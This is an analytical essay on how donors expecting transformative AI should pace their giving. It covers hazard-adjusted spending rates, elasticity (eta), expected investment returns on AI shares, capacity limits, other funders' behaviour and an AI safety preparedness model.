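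The donor should divide the $10 million in proportion to those years, with $1.8 million for elections and $8.2 million for research, and spend each budget at its own rate. Spending from each starts at about $905,000 a year, for a total of 18% of the endowment. If TAI has not arrived after five years, the donor is giving $91,000 a year to election work and $670,000 to research. Applying the 51% rate to the whole endowment would spend the research money sooner than necessary.

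Lead times affect this division even when the hazard is constant. If two types of grant are identical except that one takes two years to work, the slower type should get 45% of the money and the faster type 55%, but the donor should spend at the same overall rate as without the delay.

Cotton-Barratt likewise suggested a portfolio of separate efforts for early and late arrival instead of one strategy meant to suit both. Coefficient Giving similarly has one team that plans for TAI within the next few years, while its other AI teams hedge across possible dates. One objection raised in reply to Ord's *Broad Timelines* is that work aimed at short timelines usually remains useful if TAI comes late, whereas work aimed at long timelines is less often useful if TAI comes early. A donor who agrees should make the early budget larger than the probabilities alone would justify.

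### How fast a donor can give money well

A spending rule may require more grants than anyone can find and check. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, but says staff time is still the main limit on its impact.

It has raised this limit partly by changing its procedures. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the lead investigator. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved a $10 million grant to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute encouraging top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Making larger grants also helps, since a $160 million grant like the one to Resolution does not need a thousand times the staff time of a $160,000 one.

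Suppose the donor in the running example can give away only $600,000 a year effectively. Under the 11% rule, they would start by giving $1.1 million. With the limit, the best plan is to give $600,000 a year until the endowment falls to $600,000/0.11 = $5.5 million, and then return to 11%. At a 5% return, the endowment takes almost 24 years to fall that far, and the chance that TAI will not have arrived by then is only 9%. After ten years the endowment is worth $8.7 million, compared with $5.5 million without the limit. The limit does as much harm as losing about 10% of the endowment at the start.

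A limit that grows is much less harmful. If it starts at $300,000 and doubles every year, it stops constraining spending in less than two years. Coefficient Giving's commitments have grown at least that fast, though such growth may be easier for a funder with experienced staff and established grantees than for a new foundation. A donor with $10 million may face little limit, because a few known organisations could absorb $1.1 million a year.

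The harm is greatest when the deadline is near. If TAI will certainly arrive in five years and the donor can give only $1 million a year, half of the original $10 million goes unused. With a two-year lead time, 70% of it does no good before arrival. Waiting for a clear warning would not help much. Cook and Corlouer assume, in the versions of their model with a warning, that funders could spend only 10% of their money in six months, or 20% in a year. If similar limits apply after TAI arrives and AI labour does not remove them, b is lower as well.

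When the best opportunities come later, a limit on annual giving is a reason to give more now. With Ord's k of −8%, the donor would start at $300,000 a year and increase giving by 2% a year. If giving can never exceed $600,000 a year, the donor should start at about $373,000, because they would otherwise save more than they could give away well later. If the limit is below $500,000, the endowment's annual earnings at a 5% return, the donor can never spend the endowment down and should give at the limit from the start.

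## Setting the expected return and finding when it outweighs the hazard

The donor in the running example earns 5% a year after inflation, roughly the long-run return on shares. Many people who expect TAI soon hope for far more. In Forethought's podcast episode, MacAskill and Davidson suggest that AI investments could plausibly return ten to a hundred times the money put in. Whether returns that high would justify waiting despite a high hazard depends on eta and on whether the gains come while the donor can still spend them.

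### How eta determines the effect of a higher return

The spending rule for a constant hazard can also take this form:

spending rate = [d + h − (1 − eta) × r] / eta.

If the hazard and the return both go up, the spending rate stays the same only when

(1 − eta) × (rise in r) = rise in h.

At eta = 0.5, the return must rise by ten percentage points to offset a five-point rise in the hazard. At eta = 0.7, it must rise by almost 17 points. At eta = 1, the left side is zero, so no return can offset any rise in the hazard. When eta is above 1, a higher return raises the spending rate, as a higher hazard does.

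To see why eta = 1 is the dividing line, suppose waiting doubles the donor's money. If eta is 1, each extra dollar does half as much good when the donor spends twice as much, so there is no more reason to wait than before. If eta is lower, the extra dollars keep more than half their value, and waiting looks better. If eta is higher, they keep less than half, and the donor does better to give more now, since there will be plenty later.

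The table applies the rule at h = 10% and d = 1%. In the last column, the return is 50% for three years, which multiplies invested money by about 4.5, and 5% after that.

| eta | r = 5% | r = 20% | r = 50% | 50% for three years, then 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17% | 2% | save everything | 5.5% |
| 0.7 | 13.6% | 7.1% | save everything | 8.3% |
| 1 | 11% | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| 2 | 8% | 15.5% | 30.5% | 14.3% |

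Two donors who agree that they can earn 20% should therefore do opposite things if one has an eta of 0.5 and the other an eta of 2. "Save everything" means that postponing the whole plan always improves it. At eta = 0.7, this is true only if the return is above about 37%, which would multiply the endowment by ten in a little over six years. At eta = 0.5, it is true above 22%.

Nothing grows that fast forever, so the last column is more realistic. Even a donor with an eta of 0.5 who expects three years of exceptional returns should keep giving 5.5% a year in the meantime, because the first grants in any year do so much good.

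A higher return helps the donor even when it doesn't change the spending rate. With logarithmic value, raising r from 5% to 20% helps as much as starting with almost four times the endowment. First-year giving stays at $1.1 million, but then grows by 9% a year instead of shrinking by 6%.

### A break-even test for small donors

A small donor in a large field hardly affects the value of the next dollar. Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit over $1 billion to AI safety in 2026. If the good done depends on the logarithm of the field's total funding, a donor who doubles their giving from $1.1 million to $2.2 million makes the next dollar only about 0.1% less valuable. For this donor eta is close to zero, though it may be 1 for the field as a whole.

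Such a donor has no reason to spread gifts over several years. If a dollar will do more expected good next year, they should keep everything, and if it will do less, they should give everything now. Waiting a year pays only if

(1 + r)(1 − h)(1 − d)(1 − k) > 1,

where h is the chance that TAI arrives within the year and k is the yearly fall in the value of giving as windows close. With d at 1%, the donor needs at least these returns:

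| Chance of TAI within the year | k = 0 | k = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 4% | 30% |
| 10% | 12% | 40% |
| 40% | 68% | 110% |

A 5% return is high enough to justify waiting only in the top left cell. That cell is close to the expert panel's forecast, so a small donor who trusts the panel and expects no giving opportunities to close can wait. In the running example, the donor needs a 12% return. The right-hand column shows that k can matter more than the hazard, and k may well be high for a small donor if larger donors earn the same returns and later spend them on the same projects.

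A donor who finds that the expected return outweighs the hazard this year has to check again next year. If the numbers never change, they will never give anything, so a small donor who decides to wait should have some idea of what would lead them to give.

High returns alone give small donors a stronger reason to wait than large donors have, because large donors run into diminishing returns when they spend the money. MacAskill and Davidson's labour argument, however, gives large donors the stronger reason to wait, because the hiring limit mostly affects them.

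### Which returns the donor can spend

In these formulas, r is the conditional return, which is the expected return in worlds where TAI has not yet arrived. A dollar saved for 2030 does good only if TAI has not arrived by then, so the donor should count only its growth in those worlds.

Suppose an AI investment multiplies by ten if TAI arrives, which has a 10% chance each year, and loses 5% in any other year. Its expected return is

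0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0.95 − 1 = 85.5%.

If money is worthless after TAI arrives, a small donor who used that figure in the break-even test would wrongly conclude that waiting a year does 65% more good. They could never spend the tenfold gain. The investment's return conditional on TAI not having arrived is −5%, so waiting a year does about 15% *less* good. For a donor with logarithmic value, holding this investment instead of one that earns 5% is as bad as losing 60% of the endowment at the start.

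The reverse case is an investment that earns 15% a year until TAI arrives and then loses everything. Its expected return is only 3.5%, but its conditional return is 15%, which is enough for the small donor to wait. Someone facing a hard deadline should prefer investments that do well if TAI arrives late.

The earlier result that a constant hazard does not affect how much investment risk to take assumes that TAI's arrival is independent of returns. AI shares are the clearest case where it is not. *Hedging the Singularity* gives a reason to expect them to resemble the tenfold investment. In its model, a singularity makes AI companies richer while ordinary investors lose income, so investors buy AI shares partly as insurance. With a 1% chance of a singularity each year, they pay roughly twice as much per dollar of dividends for AI shares as for others. This insurance is worth less the more likely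 a singularity is to cause extinction, because nobody would be left to collect on it. A donor whose money becomes useless when TAI arrives would likewise be paying for insurance they can't use.

The choice is different if money keeps some of its value. With logarithmic value and b = 10, the best plan would put about 44% of the endowment in the tenfold investment and the rest at 5%.

Other investors also have to think in conditional terms. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, point out that investors place no value on a payment that arrives when they are dead or too rich to care about it. Suppose a share and a bond both pay out in 2036. If investors come to think there is a 50% chance that money will be worthless to them by then, and change no other belief, both prices halve and their ratio stays the same. High prices for AI shares relative to bonds therefore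 reflect what investors expect to happen if money still matters to them, and don't indicate how likely that is.

However, a single jump on the day of arrival is an extreme assumption. AI shares have already risen a great deal without TAI, and they could rise much further as it approaches. If the tenfold gain comes shortly before the deadline instead of on it, a small donor who holds the investment until then and gives away the proceeds does 6.4 times as much expected good as one who gives now. If the donor is unsure whether the gain will come in time, a chance of about 16% is enough to justify holding. With k at 20%, the required chance rises to about 41%.

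MacAskill and Davidson want donors to spend during the intelligence explosion, so on their view most of the gain arrives in time. A donor who expects the important decisions to be made before share prices respond should use an expected return much closer to −5%.

### How much AI investments might return

A return of ten to a hundred times means little without a time period. Tenfold growth is 58% a year over five years but 26% a year over ten, and hundredfold growth over five years is 151% a year.

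When Dickens published his donation model in May 2026, a commenter, OscarD, said it should include investment returns and thought 50–100% a year was reasonable for hedge funds that bet on AI. OscarD based this on the funds' track record and a rough calculation. If AI, robotics, semiconductors and their suppliers make up about 3% of the world's capital today and the vast majority after an intelligence explosion, just owning a share of them would return about thirtyfold over a decade.

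Thirtyfold growth over ten years is about 40% a year, already below OscarD's range, though he thought more targeted bets could do better. His calculation also credits today's owners with growth that new capital will fund, and the investors who supply that capital will expect a share of the profits. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) puts the capital spending of five large technology firms at $155 billion in 2022 and a forecast $755 billion in 2026. Because the calculation runs until after an intelligence explosion, much of the gain may also come too late for a donor with a hard deadline.

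The size of the companies also limits returns. SpaceX, which has invested heavily in AI, went public in June at a valuation of $1.75 trillion (Tangermann, 2026, *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*). If it grew tenfold, it would be worth more than half of America's yearly output. If it grew a hundredfold, it would be worth more than five times that output, which is hard to imagine before TAI changes the world. A smaller company could still grow a hundredfold before TAI, but a donor would have to pick it in advance.

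Dickens replied that OscarD should either extrapolate from history, which means using the long-run market return of about 5%, or rely on a specific view about AI and explain why other investors have not already priced it in. He cited research finding that shares that do especially well over three to five years tend to do worse than the market afterwards, and that successful funds tend to fall back to average. He thought that, by default, a few years of 50–100% returns are weak evidence of lower future returns, but he accepted that AI shares may still be a good investment.

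Dickens is right about the funds' record. Another advantage of his 5% is that it comes from years without TAI, so it is already conditional on TAI not arriving. But a donor who puts the hazard at 10% does have a specific view, and that view could justify assuming a higher return if other investors do not share it.

### What interest rates show about investors' expectations

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, looked for evidence of that view in interest rates. People who expect to be much richer soon, or dead, have less reason to save, so either expectation reduces the supply of loans and raises real interest rates. Share prices are harder to interpret, because extinction would make shares worthless while rapid growth might make them more valuable.

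In the forum post that preceded the paper, Chow and colleagues concluded from low 30- to 50-year real rates that either TAI was unlikely for decades or investors were badly underestimating it. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), a podcast recorded in March, Halperin gave the 30-year real rate as 2.75%. That was the highest in 20 to 25 years, but far below the rate he would expect if investors thought growth would soon reach 30% a year. He attributed most of the rise since the pandemic to the fight against inflation.

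By a rough calculation, investors who believed in a 10% yearly hazard of an event that makes money meaningless would want about ten extra percentage points of interest a year, which is not compatible with a rate of 2.75%. That rate might be compatible with even odds of such an event by 2056, which imply a hazard of 2.3% a year and would add only 2.3 points. This would leave about 0.4% for everything else, which is low by past standards but higher than the real rates of 2020. The 2.3% hazard is also close to the 2.1% implied by the expert panel's answers for the years to 2050. On this evidence, investors could agree with the panel but could hardly agree with the donor in the running example.

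The link between TAI and interest rates is in doubt. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that the effect depends on the kind of growth. If growth brings new goods that people badly want, such as longer healthy lives, they may save more to buy them. Caleb Maresca's models give very different results depending on their assumptions. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, households compete to be wealthy when TAI arrives, because wealth then determines how much AI labour they control. One-year interest rates rise to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without the competition. In a newer model, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% and the safe rate falls to near zero, while the extra return on shares rises from 6% to over 20%.

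Bond investors' behavior so far fits the newer model better. Andrews and Farboodi studied US government bonds around 30 major AI releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls came mainly around the 17 releases after which Metaculus forecasters predicted an earlier arrival of general AI. The result held when they controlled for other economic news and when they left out individual releases, but leaving out certain pairs or trios made it statistically insignificant.

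So investors do seem to react to AI progress, but not in the direction that Chow and colleagues predicted. In a standard model, yields fall when people expect slower consumption growth or a lower chance of an extreme outcome, and it would be odd for faster AI progress to cause either expectation. Andrews and Farboodi discuss other explanations, including that the gains go to wealthy people who save most of them and that faster growth makes government debt safer. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* estimates that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of US debt and lower yields by about 0.7 percentage points if investors fully allowed for it. Andrews and Farboodi also cite a follow-up, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), in which yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of models that anyone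 can download. This suggests that bond investors care about who profits from AI as well as how fast it improves.

Low interest rates are therefore only weak evidence that TAI is far off or that AI shares are cheap, which a donor hoping for tenfold gains needs to know. Andrews and Farboodi found little unusual movement in the S&P 500 or in the shares of the chipmaker Nvidia around the same releases. Stock investors may have anticipated the news or thought it didn't matter for profits.

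### Choosing a number for r

Wachter and Wachter offer the most usable estimate for shares in general. They ask how productive AI must become for the technology firms' spending to pay off, then work out what that implies for the economy. Expected long-run growth is about 7% a year, with a great deal of risk. The safe interest rate rises by about half a percentage point and the extra return on shares by about three percentage points. Adding both increases to the donor's 5% gives 8.5%.

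At an 8.5% return, the spending rate in the running example falls from 17% to 13.5% if eta is 0.5, stays at 11% if eta is 1, and rises from 8% to almost 10% if eta is 2. For a small donor, 8.5% is still below the 12% break-even return. Even 8.5% may be too high for a conditional return, since part of it comes from sudden leaps in AI productivity, and some of those leaps would be TAI.

A donor who thinks investors are seriously wrong about AI can justify a higher expected return, but only while other investors are coming to agree, and only if they do so before TAI arrives. If that takes three years and the return is 50% a year, the last column of the first table applies. I would be wary of any plan that needs 50% a year for longer than that.

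High returns on AI shares would also come with large price swings. Anthropic's shares, offered at $83, opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed that day at $97.17, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). CNA's *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* (2026) reports that they had dropped below the offer price by 24 November. A donor who had to sell that day to fund a grant would have raised over 25% less than one who sold at the opening price five days earlier.

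Swings like these reduce how fast money compounds. A share with an expected return of 20% and a yearly volatility of 60% typically grows by only about 2% a year, because compound growth is lower than the expected return by half the variance. If value is logarithmic, the donor should compare investments by this lower number, and can raise it by holding many AI companies instead of one. Selling enough shares in advance to cover the next year or two of grants keeps a bad month from interrupting a grantee's work.

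### Whether investing in AI brings TAI closer

Mowshowitz's objection that investing in AI may bring the danger sooner is weak for a donor with $10 million. Someone who buys existing shares pays the previous owner, and helps the company only by making it very slightly easier to raise money. Even if the $10 million all went to extra spending on data centres, it would add about 0.0013% to the $755 billion that Wachter and Wachter report for 2026. If progress were proportional to spending, TAI would arrive about seven minutes earlier.

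The objection matters more for a very large foundation, or for anyone who buys new shares from an AI developer. A donor who objects to holding AI shares can hold other investments. If AI shares would have earned 3.5 percentage points more a year before transformative AI arrives, avoiding them is as bad for a donor with logarithmic value as losing 27% of the endowment at the start.

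## Accounting for what other donors will do

The spending rules so far assume that the donor is the only funder of a cause. Most donors share their cause with others, so how much good an extra dollar does depends on how much everyone gives that year. A donor therefore has a reason to wait if the others are spending too fast, and a reason to give sooner if a lot of new money is coming, before it arrives.

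### Why patient donors let impatient ones pay first

*Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell, 2021) analyses donors who fund the same good but discount the future at different rates. In the simplest versions of the model, patient donors spend nothing at first and impatient donors spend nothing later.

A simple example without TAI shows why. Two donors have $10 million each, and the good they do each year is logarithmic in their combined giving. Both discount future benefits by 1% a year for other risks, and the impatient donor discounts them by a further 2% simply for coming later. Alone, the impatient donor would spend 3% of their money a year, and with a 5% return their giving would grow by 2% a year. If the patient donor saves a dollar for a year, it earns 5%, loses 1% to risk, and loses another 2% of its value because the impatient donor is giving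 more by then. The dollar still does about 2% more expected good than if it had been given a year earlier, so the patient donor saves everything while the impatient donor is giving.

The handover comes when the impatient donor runs out of money. Total giving cannot jump at that moment. If it jumped up, the patient donor would do better to start a little sooner, and if it fell, the impatient donor would do better to hold something back. With a as the impatient donor's total discount rate and b as the patient donor's, this fixes the wait at

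T = (1/a) × ln(1 + (a × impatient donor's fund) / (b × patient donor's fund)).

Here the wait is 46 years, by which time the patient donor has $101 million.

The impatient donor starts by giving $400,000 a year, rather than the $300,000 they would give if they were alone, because the patient donor will cover the later years. They do better still if they can commit to a schedule before the patient donor chooses one, which Trammell calls a first-mover advantage. They would then start at $495,000 a year and run out after 31 years, so the patient donor would have to take over from them 15 years sooner.

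Small patient donors gain the most, relative to their size, from acting on their own low discount rate. Trammell found that this relative gain typically grows without limit as the patient donor's share of the initial money falls towards zero. A bigger impatient fund takes longer to run out, so the patient donor's 2% a year compounds for longer.

### What a shared hazard does to patience

A 10% hazard of TAI raises both donors' discount rates by ten percentage points, to 11% and 13%. Waiting a year still makes a dollar about 2% more valuable, because the impatient donor now cuts their giving by 8% a year, which offsets the extra risk to savings. But the impatient donor runs out of money much sooner, so the patient donor has less time to benefit. The table assumes that the patient donor has $10 million and that neither donor commits first. The last column compares a dollar kept until the handover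 with a dollar given today, after allowing for all the risks.

| Impatient donor's fund | Hazard | Patient donor's wait | Relative value of a saved dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 0 | 46 years | 2.5 |
| $10 million | 10% | 6 years | 1.13 |
| $1 billion | 0 | 190 years | 45 |
| $1 billion | 10% | 37 years | 2.1 |

With equal funds, the gain from patience is 150% without the hazard but only 13% with it. The hazard also leaves little advantage in moving first, which shortens the patient donor's wait only from 6.0 years to 5.4.

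The bottom row still favours waiting, but I would not rely on it. The 2.1 depends on the case where TAI has not arrived after 37 years, which has only a 2.5% chance. In that case, the large fund has cut its giving from $131 million a year to less than $7 million and no new donor has appeared.

These results require both donors to assume the same hazard. If two equally patient donors disagree about when TAI will come, the one who expects it sooner acts as the impatient donor. If they have $10 million each and put the hazard at 50% and 3%, the first donor starts by giving $5.5 million a year and runs out after about five years, and the second gives nothing until then. Both are content with this because each thinks the other is funding the less important years.

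### Spending faster or slower than the field

In the interview with Wiblin and colleagues, Trammell concluded from this kind of reasoning that a donor who thinks a field as a whole spends too slowly should give everything now, and one who thinks it spends too fast should save everything. He called the usual habit of giving a fixed percentage of income each year "almost certainly wrong". Tristan Cook's *Being specific about empirical beliefs that push for more patience* also defines patience relative to what the community already spends, so a patient donor in this sense might still want to spend quickly by ordinary standards.

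Trammell roughly estimated at the time that donors in effective altruism were spending 5% of their assets a year, a rate he thought slightly high. But he agreed that anyone who expected TAI within a decade had an important and brief opportunity to spend. For the donor in the running example, 5% is less than half the right rate.

How much a donor should adjust their own spending to correct the field's pace depends on the size of their endowment. Suppose the other donors hold $9 billion and will spend 5% of it a year whatever anyone else does. With logarithmic value and a 5% return, a donor with $1 billion who thinks 11% is the right annual rate should start by giving $295 million a year, or 30% of their own endowment, and would run out after a little over eight years. A donor with $10 million should give everything within about ten months, because even that barely changes the field's total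 spending. If the others were spending 20% a year, both donors should save everything at first.

But other donors may react. Trammell thought that most of the listeners' gifts and savings would change what Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, did with its own money. He expected Open Philanthropy to spend, on average, a dollar more for every dollar a listener saved. To avoid this, he suggested that a patient donor could promise to match what others spend on a cause in, say, twenty years, which would give them a reason to spend more slowly. At a hazard rate of 10% a year, there is only a 14% chance that TAI would not have arrived by then.

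### How much new money may arrive

The amount of money in a field can also change quickly. In May 2026, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the planned share offerings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create about $370 billion in philanthropic assets (reported in Smith 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, put the figure at perhaps $400 billion, with roughly half of it in the OpenAI Foundation (Asterisk 2026, *What should we do about all this AI money?*). The Foundation's end-2025 assets and the Anthropic co-founders' pledges already come to about $279 billion, so these totals are plausible if the share prices hold.

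In Ransohoff's model, the donors spend 10% of their assets a year, which would be roughly $40 billion. That is four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends, but only about 6% of the $617 billion Americans gave in 2025 (Fore, 2026, *Even as Elon Musk calls philanthropy ‘very hard,’ everyday Americans gave a record $617 billion*).

The 10% is the weaker of the two inputs. Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford who debated Berger at the Asterisk event, said even wealthy people have tended to give only 1% or 1.5% a year. On $400 billion, that would be $4–6 billion. He worried that advisers would steer new donors towards donor-advised funds, which have no minimum payout. Berger thought these funds pay out around 20% a year on average, but Reich replied that the industry does not publish figures for individual funds, so some could sit untouched for a lifetime. Fortune's commentary also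 calls follow-through on the Giving Pledge, a public promise that many billionaires began making in 2010, underwhelming.

Reich also acknowledged that 10% could be too low, because people who expect abundance after AGI within ten or twenty years have a reason to give much faster before then. He mentioned $50 billion or even $100 billion a year as an upper end. The plausible range therefore runs from about $4 billion to $100 billion a year.

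A donor needs to know how much others will give to their own field, which is harder to guess than the total. Berger expects historically large increases in funding for AI safety, but much of the rest may go to established causes. If a twentieth of the $40 billion went to AI safety, the field would receive $2 billion a year, about twice what Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit to it in 2026. A twentieth of $4 billion would be only $200 million.

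### Whether a tenfold gain buys more influence

Manifund answered MacAskill's case for investing by pointing to the money other donors are expected to give later. In its example, a donor can give $1 billion this year and provide half of all philanthropic funding, or invest it in AI shares and wait for it to grow tenfold. But the future donors who could give $100 billion a year also hold AI shares. After a tenfold rise they could give $1 trillion a year, and the original donor's $10 billion would be about 1% of the total. If impact is proportional to a donor's share of funding, giving now does about fifty times as much good.

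The donor's share falls because donors who are not giving yet will be giving later. The tenfold gain doesn't shrink it if everyone holds the same stocks, since everyone's money then grows in proportion. The table varies separately whether other donors' money also grows tenfold and whether new donors start giving. In every row, the donor's $1 billion becomes $10 billion, and the others who now give $1 billion a year continue to give.

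| New donors' yearly giving at today's prices | Others hold AI shares | Others' assets do not grow |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 91% |
| $4 billion | 17% | 67% |
| $40 billion | 2.4% | 20% |
| $100 billion | 1.0% | 9% |

Waiting raises the donor's share above today's 50% only if the other donors don't profit from the boom and few new donors appear. In Forethought's episode, MacAskill and Davidson say the market does not seem to be pricing in the returns they expect from AI. Even if they are right, the market's mistake helps a donor gain influence only relative to funders who share the market's view. In AI safety, many of the other funders made their money from AI. A field that depends on governments and ordinary households would be different, because their giving would not rise tenfold with the price of AI shares.

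Proportional impact is a strong assumption too. For a small donor, it is nearly the same as assuming logarithmic value, where an extra dollar is worth one divided by the field's total funding. On Manifund's figures, ignoring the hazard, giving now does about 70 times as much good as waiting if the field's eta is 1, but only 2.6 times as much if it is 0.5. Waiting does more good if eta is below about 0.35. So the argument is convincing for a field with a limited supply of good projects, but much less convincing for one that could use a trillion dollars almost as well as a billion.

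It also requires the new donors to give at about the same time as the patient donor. If they keep their money in donor-advised funds until after TAI, the first row applies. Donors who expect that should still be careful, because those funds can make grants in any year.

### Giving before the new donors do

The individual donor Jeff Kaufman made a related argument eight months before Manifund did, in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025). He imagined that other people would give his preferred charity $1 million this year and $10 million next year, and that he had $200,000 to give either all now or half in each year. The second $100,000 would raise funding by 9% if he gave it this year but by only 1% if he gave it next year. If value grows with the logarithm of funding, giving everything now does about 70% more good than splitting it, and nine times as much as giving it all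 next year.

Like a closing window, the prospect of more funding from other donors is a reason to give sooner, and it applies even if TAI never arrives. If the charity's funding will otherwise stay at $1 million, an 11% chance that it rises to $10 million next year reduces the expected value of waiting by a tenth, as much as a 10% chance of TAI does. A 50% chance of that increase reduces it by 45%.

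Kaufman noted that the money might not come, because Anthropic could fail, its share offering could take a long time, or its employees could prefer other causes. A prediction market he cited had a median offering date of June 2027, but the shares began trading in November 2026, so only the doubt about employees' preferences remains as strong as before. He also recognized the opposite mistake of giving too little before new money arrives, and wished he had given more to the careers charity 80,000 Hours before Open Philanthropy began funding it.

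He thought early gifts would be especially valuable if they helped organisations prepare to use more money, because he had found from running a project that growth takes time. If an organisation can hire well by the time the later money arrives, that money will be more useful. This weakens the simple share calculation, in which early and late gifts only compete, but it strengthens the case for giving early.

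Kaufman acted on the argument. He reports in *Donations* that he and his wife drew on savings to give $142,484 in 2025. This was 81% of their $176,400 income, up from 52% the year before. He has since explained that the new donors were part of the reason, but that how soon he expects TAI mattered more. The gift was still only about a third of the $400,000 they gave in 2021, when they earned much more.

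MacAskill and Davidson accept that the case for waiting is weaker for small donors such as this household. The expected wave of new donors weakens it further, especially for those whose favourite projects the new donors are likely to discover.

### When a gift only saves a large funder money

A small donor does not help much by giving early if a large funder would have paid for the same grant, because each dollar the small donor gives leaves an extra dollar in the large funder's account. Tristan Cook estimated the cost of this in *Calculating how much small donors funge with money that will never be spent*, where "funge" means to offset another donor's spending.

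Cook assumes that the large funder spends a fixed amount each year, always on equally good grants, until its capital is gone, and that money is useless after AGI. If the capital would last twenty years and AGI arrives after five, the funder spends only a quarter of the extra dollar left to it by the small donor's gift before AGI, so the gift does only a quarter of the good it seemed to do.

Cook applied this to Open Philanthropy's global health spending. In 2022 the organisation said its best strategy was to spend 8–10% of the relevant assets a year. Cook thought it had spent more like 2–5% in the past and gave it roughly a 20% chance of meeting the target. Using Metaculus's forecast of a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2039, he estimated that a gift to charities Open Philanthropy also funds was worth about 55% of its face value. The estimate fell to about 35% with a 25% chance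 of AGI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2030.

At the time, those charities were about seven or eight times as cost-effective as giving cash to poor people. Cook concluded that small donors should look for grants five to seven times as good as cash, just below the large funder's standard. Using the 55% figure, the minimum would be about four times as good as cash.

A commenter objected that the world may not change completely as soon as AGI arrives. Cook then added to his model a chance of around 40% that the change is slow enough for the funder to spend its remaining money, though on less effective grants. This raised the result by only about five percentage points. He was confident that the effect is real but thought it was probably smaller than his model's estimate.

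One reason it may be smaller is that Cook values all of the funder's grants equally, however much it gives in a year. If value is logarithmic, a funder that gives less later does more good with each late dollar. The share of value that a displaced gift keeps is then

(large funder's spending rate) / (spending rate the small donor thinks is right).

The next table uses the running example, where the right rate is 11%. The middle column keeps Cook's assumption of equally good grants. It also assumes that the funder spends a constant share of its remaining money and that its ability to do good does not grow.

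| Large funder's spending rate | Equally good grants | Logarithmic value |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 9% |
| 5% | 31% | 45% |
| 9% | 45% | 82% |
| 11% | 50% | 100% |

In the bottom row, the large funder will probably still have money left when TAI arrives. With logarithmic value, though, a gift that displaces its spending loses nothing, because the funder is already spending at the rate the small donor would choose, and a dollar in its account is worth as much as a dollar spent. As Cook also notes, displacement reduces a gift's value only when the large funder spends more slowly than the small donor would like. If the funder spends only 1% a year, a displaced gift is almost worthless on either assumption about value, and the small donor should find something the funder will not pay for.

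### A test for a particular donor

A small donor can put the return, the hazard and other people's giving into one comparison. If value is logarithmic in a field's total funding, waiting pays only if

(growth of own money) × (chance the money is still useful) > (growth of others' giving).

In the running example, the money has a 72% chance of still being useful after three years. At a 5% return the left side is 0.83, so the donor should wait only if others' giving will fall by more than 17%. If the donor holds AI shares and they triple before TAI arrives, the left side is 2.2, and the donor should wait if others' giving will at most double. But it will probably more than double in a field whose other funders hold the same shares. Coefficient Giving's commitments to AI safety alone have grown about sixfold in two years.

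The answer can change once the new donors are giving steadily, because others' giving may then stop growing. If it does, the donor can return to the earlier break-even test, which compares the return with the hazard. At that stage, a donor whose investments outperform those of the field's other funders has a stronger case for waiting than before the new money arrived.

A donor who supplies a tenth or more of a field's money cannot use this test, because their own giving changes the value of the next dollar. They should estimate what the other donors will spend each year and plan their own gifts around it, as in the $1 billion example. If the others are about to multiply their giving and their pledges are reliable, the donor should give heavily now and leave later funding to them.

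## Solving a fuller model of AI safety spending

The spending rules so far assume that each year's giving does good independently of other years' giving. That assumption suits malaria nets, which protect people soon after a donor buys them, but AI safety grants mostly succeed or fail when TAI arrives. A technique that researchers discover in either 2027 or 2030 may prevent a disaster in 2031. Funders of AI safety therefore care about how much research and influence has accumulated by the time TAI arrives, whenever that is.

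Cook and Corlouer built a model on this principle in October 2022. It covers all the money that funders had set aside to reduce risks from AI. They assume that a single funder controls this money and wants only to raise the chance that AGI goes well.

### Building up research and influence

The funder has money M, a stock of research R and a stock of influence I. Research includes technical knowledge and skilled people. Influence is the funder's control over how companies develop AGI, whether through personal contacts or through laws. With Cook and Corlouer's best guesses filled in, and with money in millions of dollars, the three change as follows:

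dM/dt = r(t) × M − x − y

dR/dt = x^0.3 − 0.03 × R

dI/dt = y^0.2 × I^0.3 × c(t) − 0.25 × I

Here x is yearly spending on research and y is yearly spending on influence. The exponents mean steeply diminishing returns. Spending ten times as much on research in a year only doubles the research gained, so $1 billion in one year buys a fifth as much research as $100 million a year for ten years. Research loses 3% of its usefulness each year, and influence fades much faster. Existing influence makes new influence easier to gain, but c(t) falls as more groups compete for influence, until a unit costs fifty times what it did in 2015.

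The two stocks combine into preparedness, P:

P = (0.6 × R^0.3 + 0.4 × I^0.3)^(1/0.3)

This form lets one stock partly replace the other. A funder with research but no influence is 18% as prepared as one that also has an equal amount of influence. With influence but no research, the figure is 5%.

Preparedness determines the chance of success, Q, if AGI arrives at that moment:

Q = 1/(1 + e^(−l × (P − P₀)))

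This is an S-shaped curve. It is nearly flat when the funder is badly prepared, steepest at P₀, where the odds are even, and flat again near certainty. The parameter l sets how steep it is. The funder then weights the chance of success at each date by the probability p(t) that AGI arrives then, and maximises

∫ p(t) × Q(t) × e^(−dt) dt, summed from now onward.

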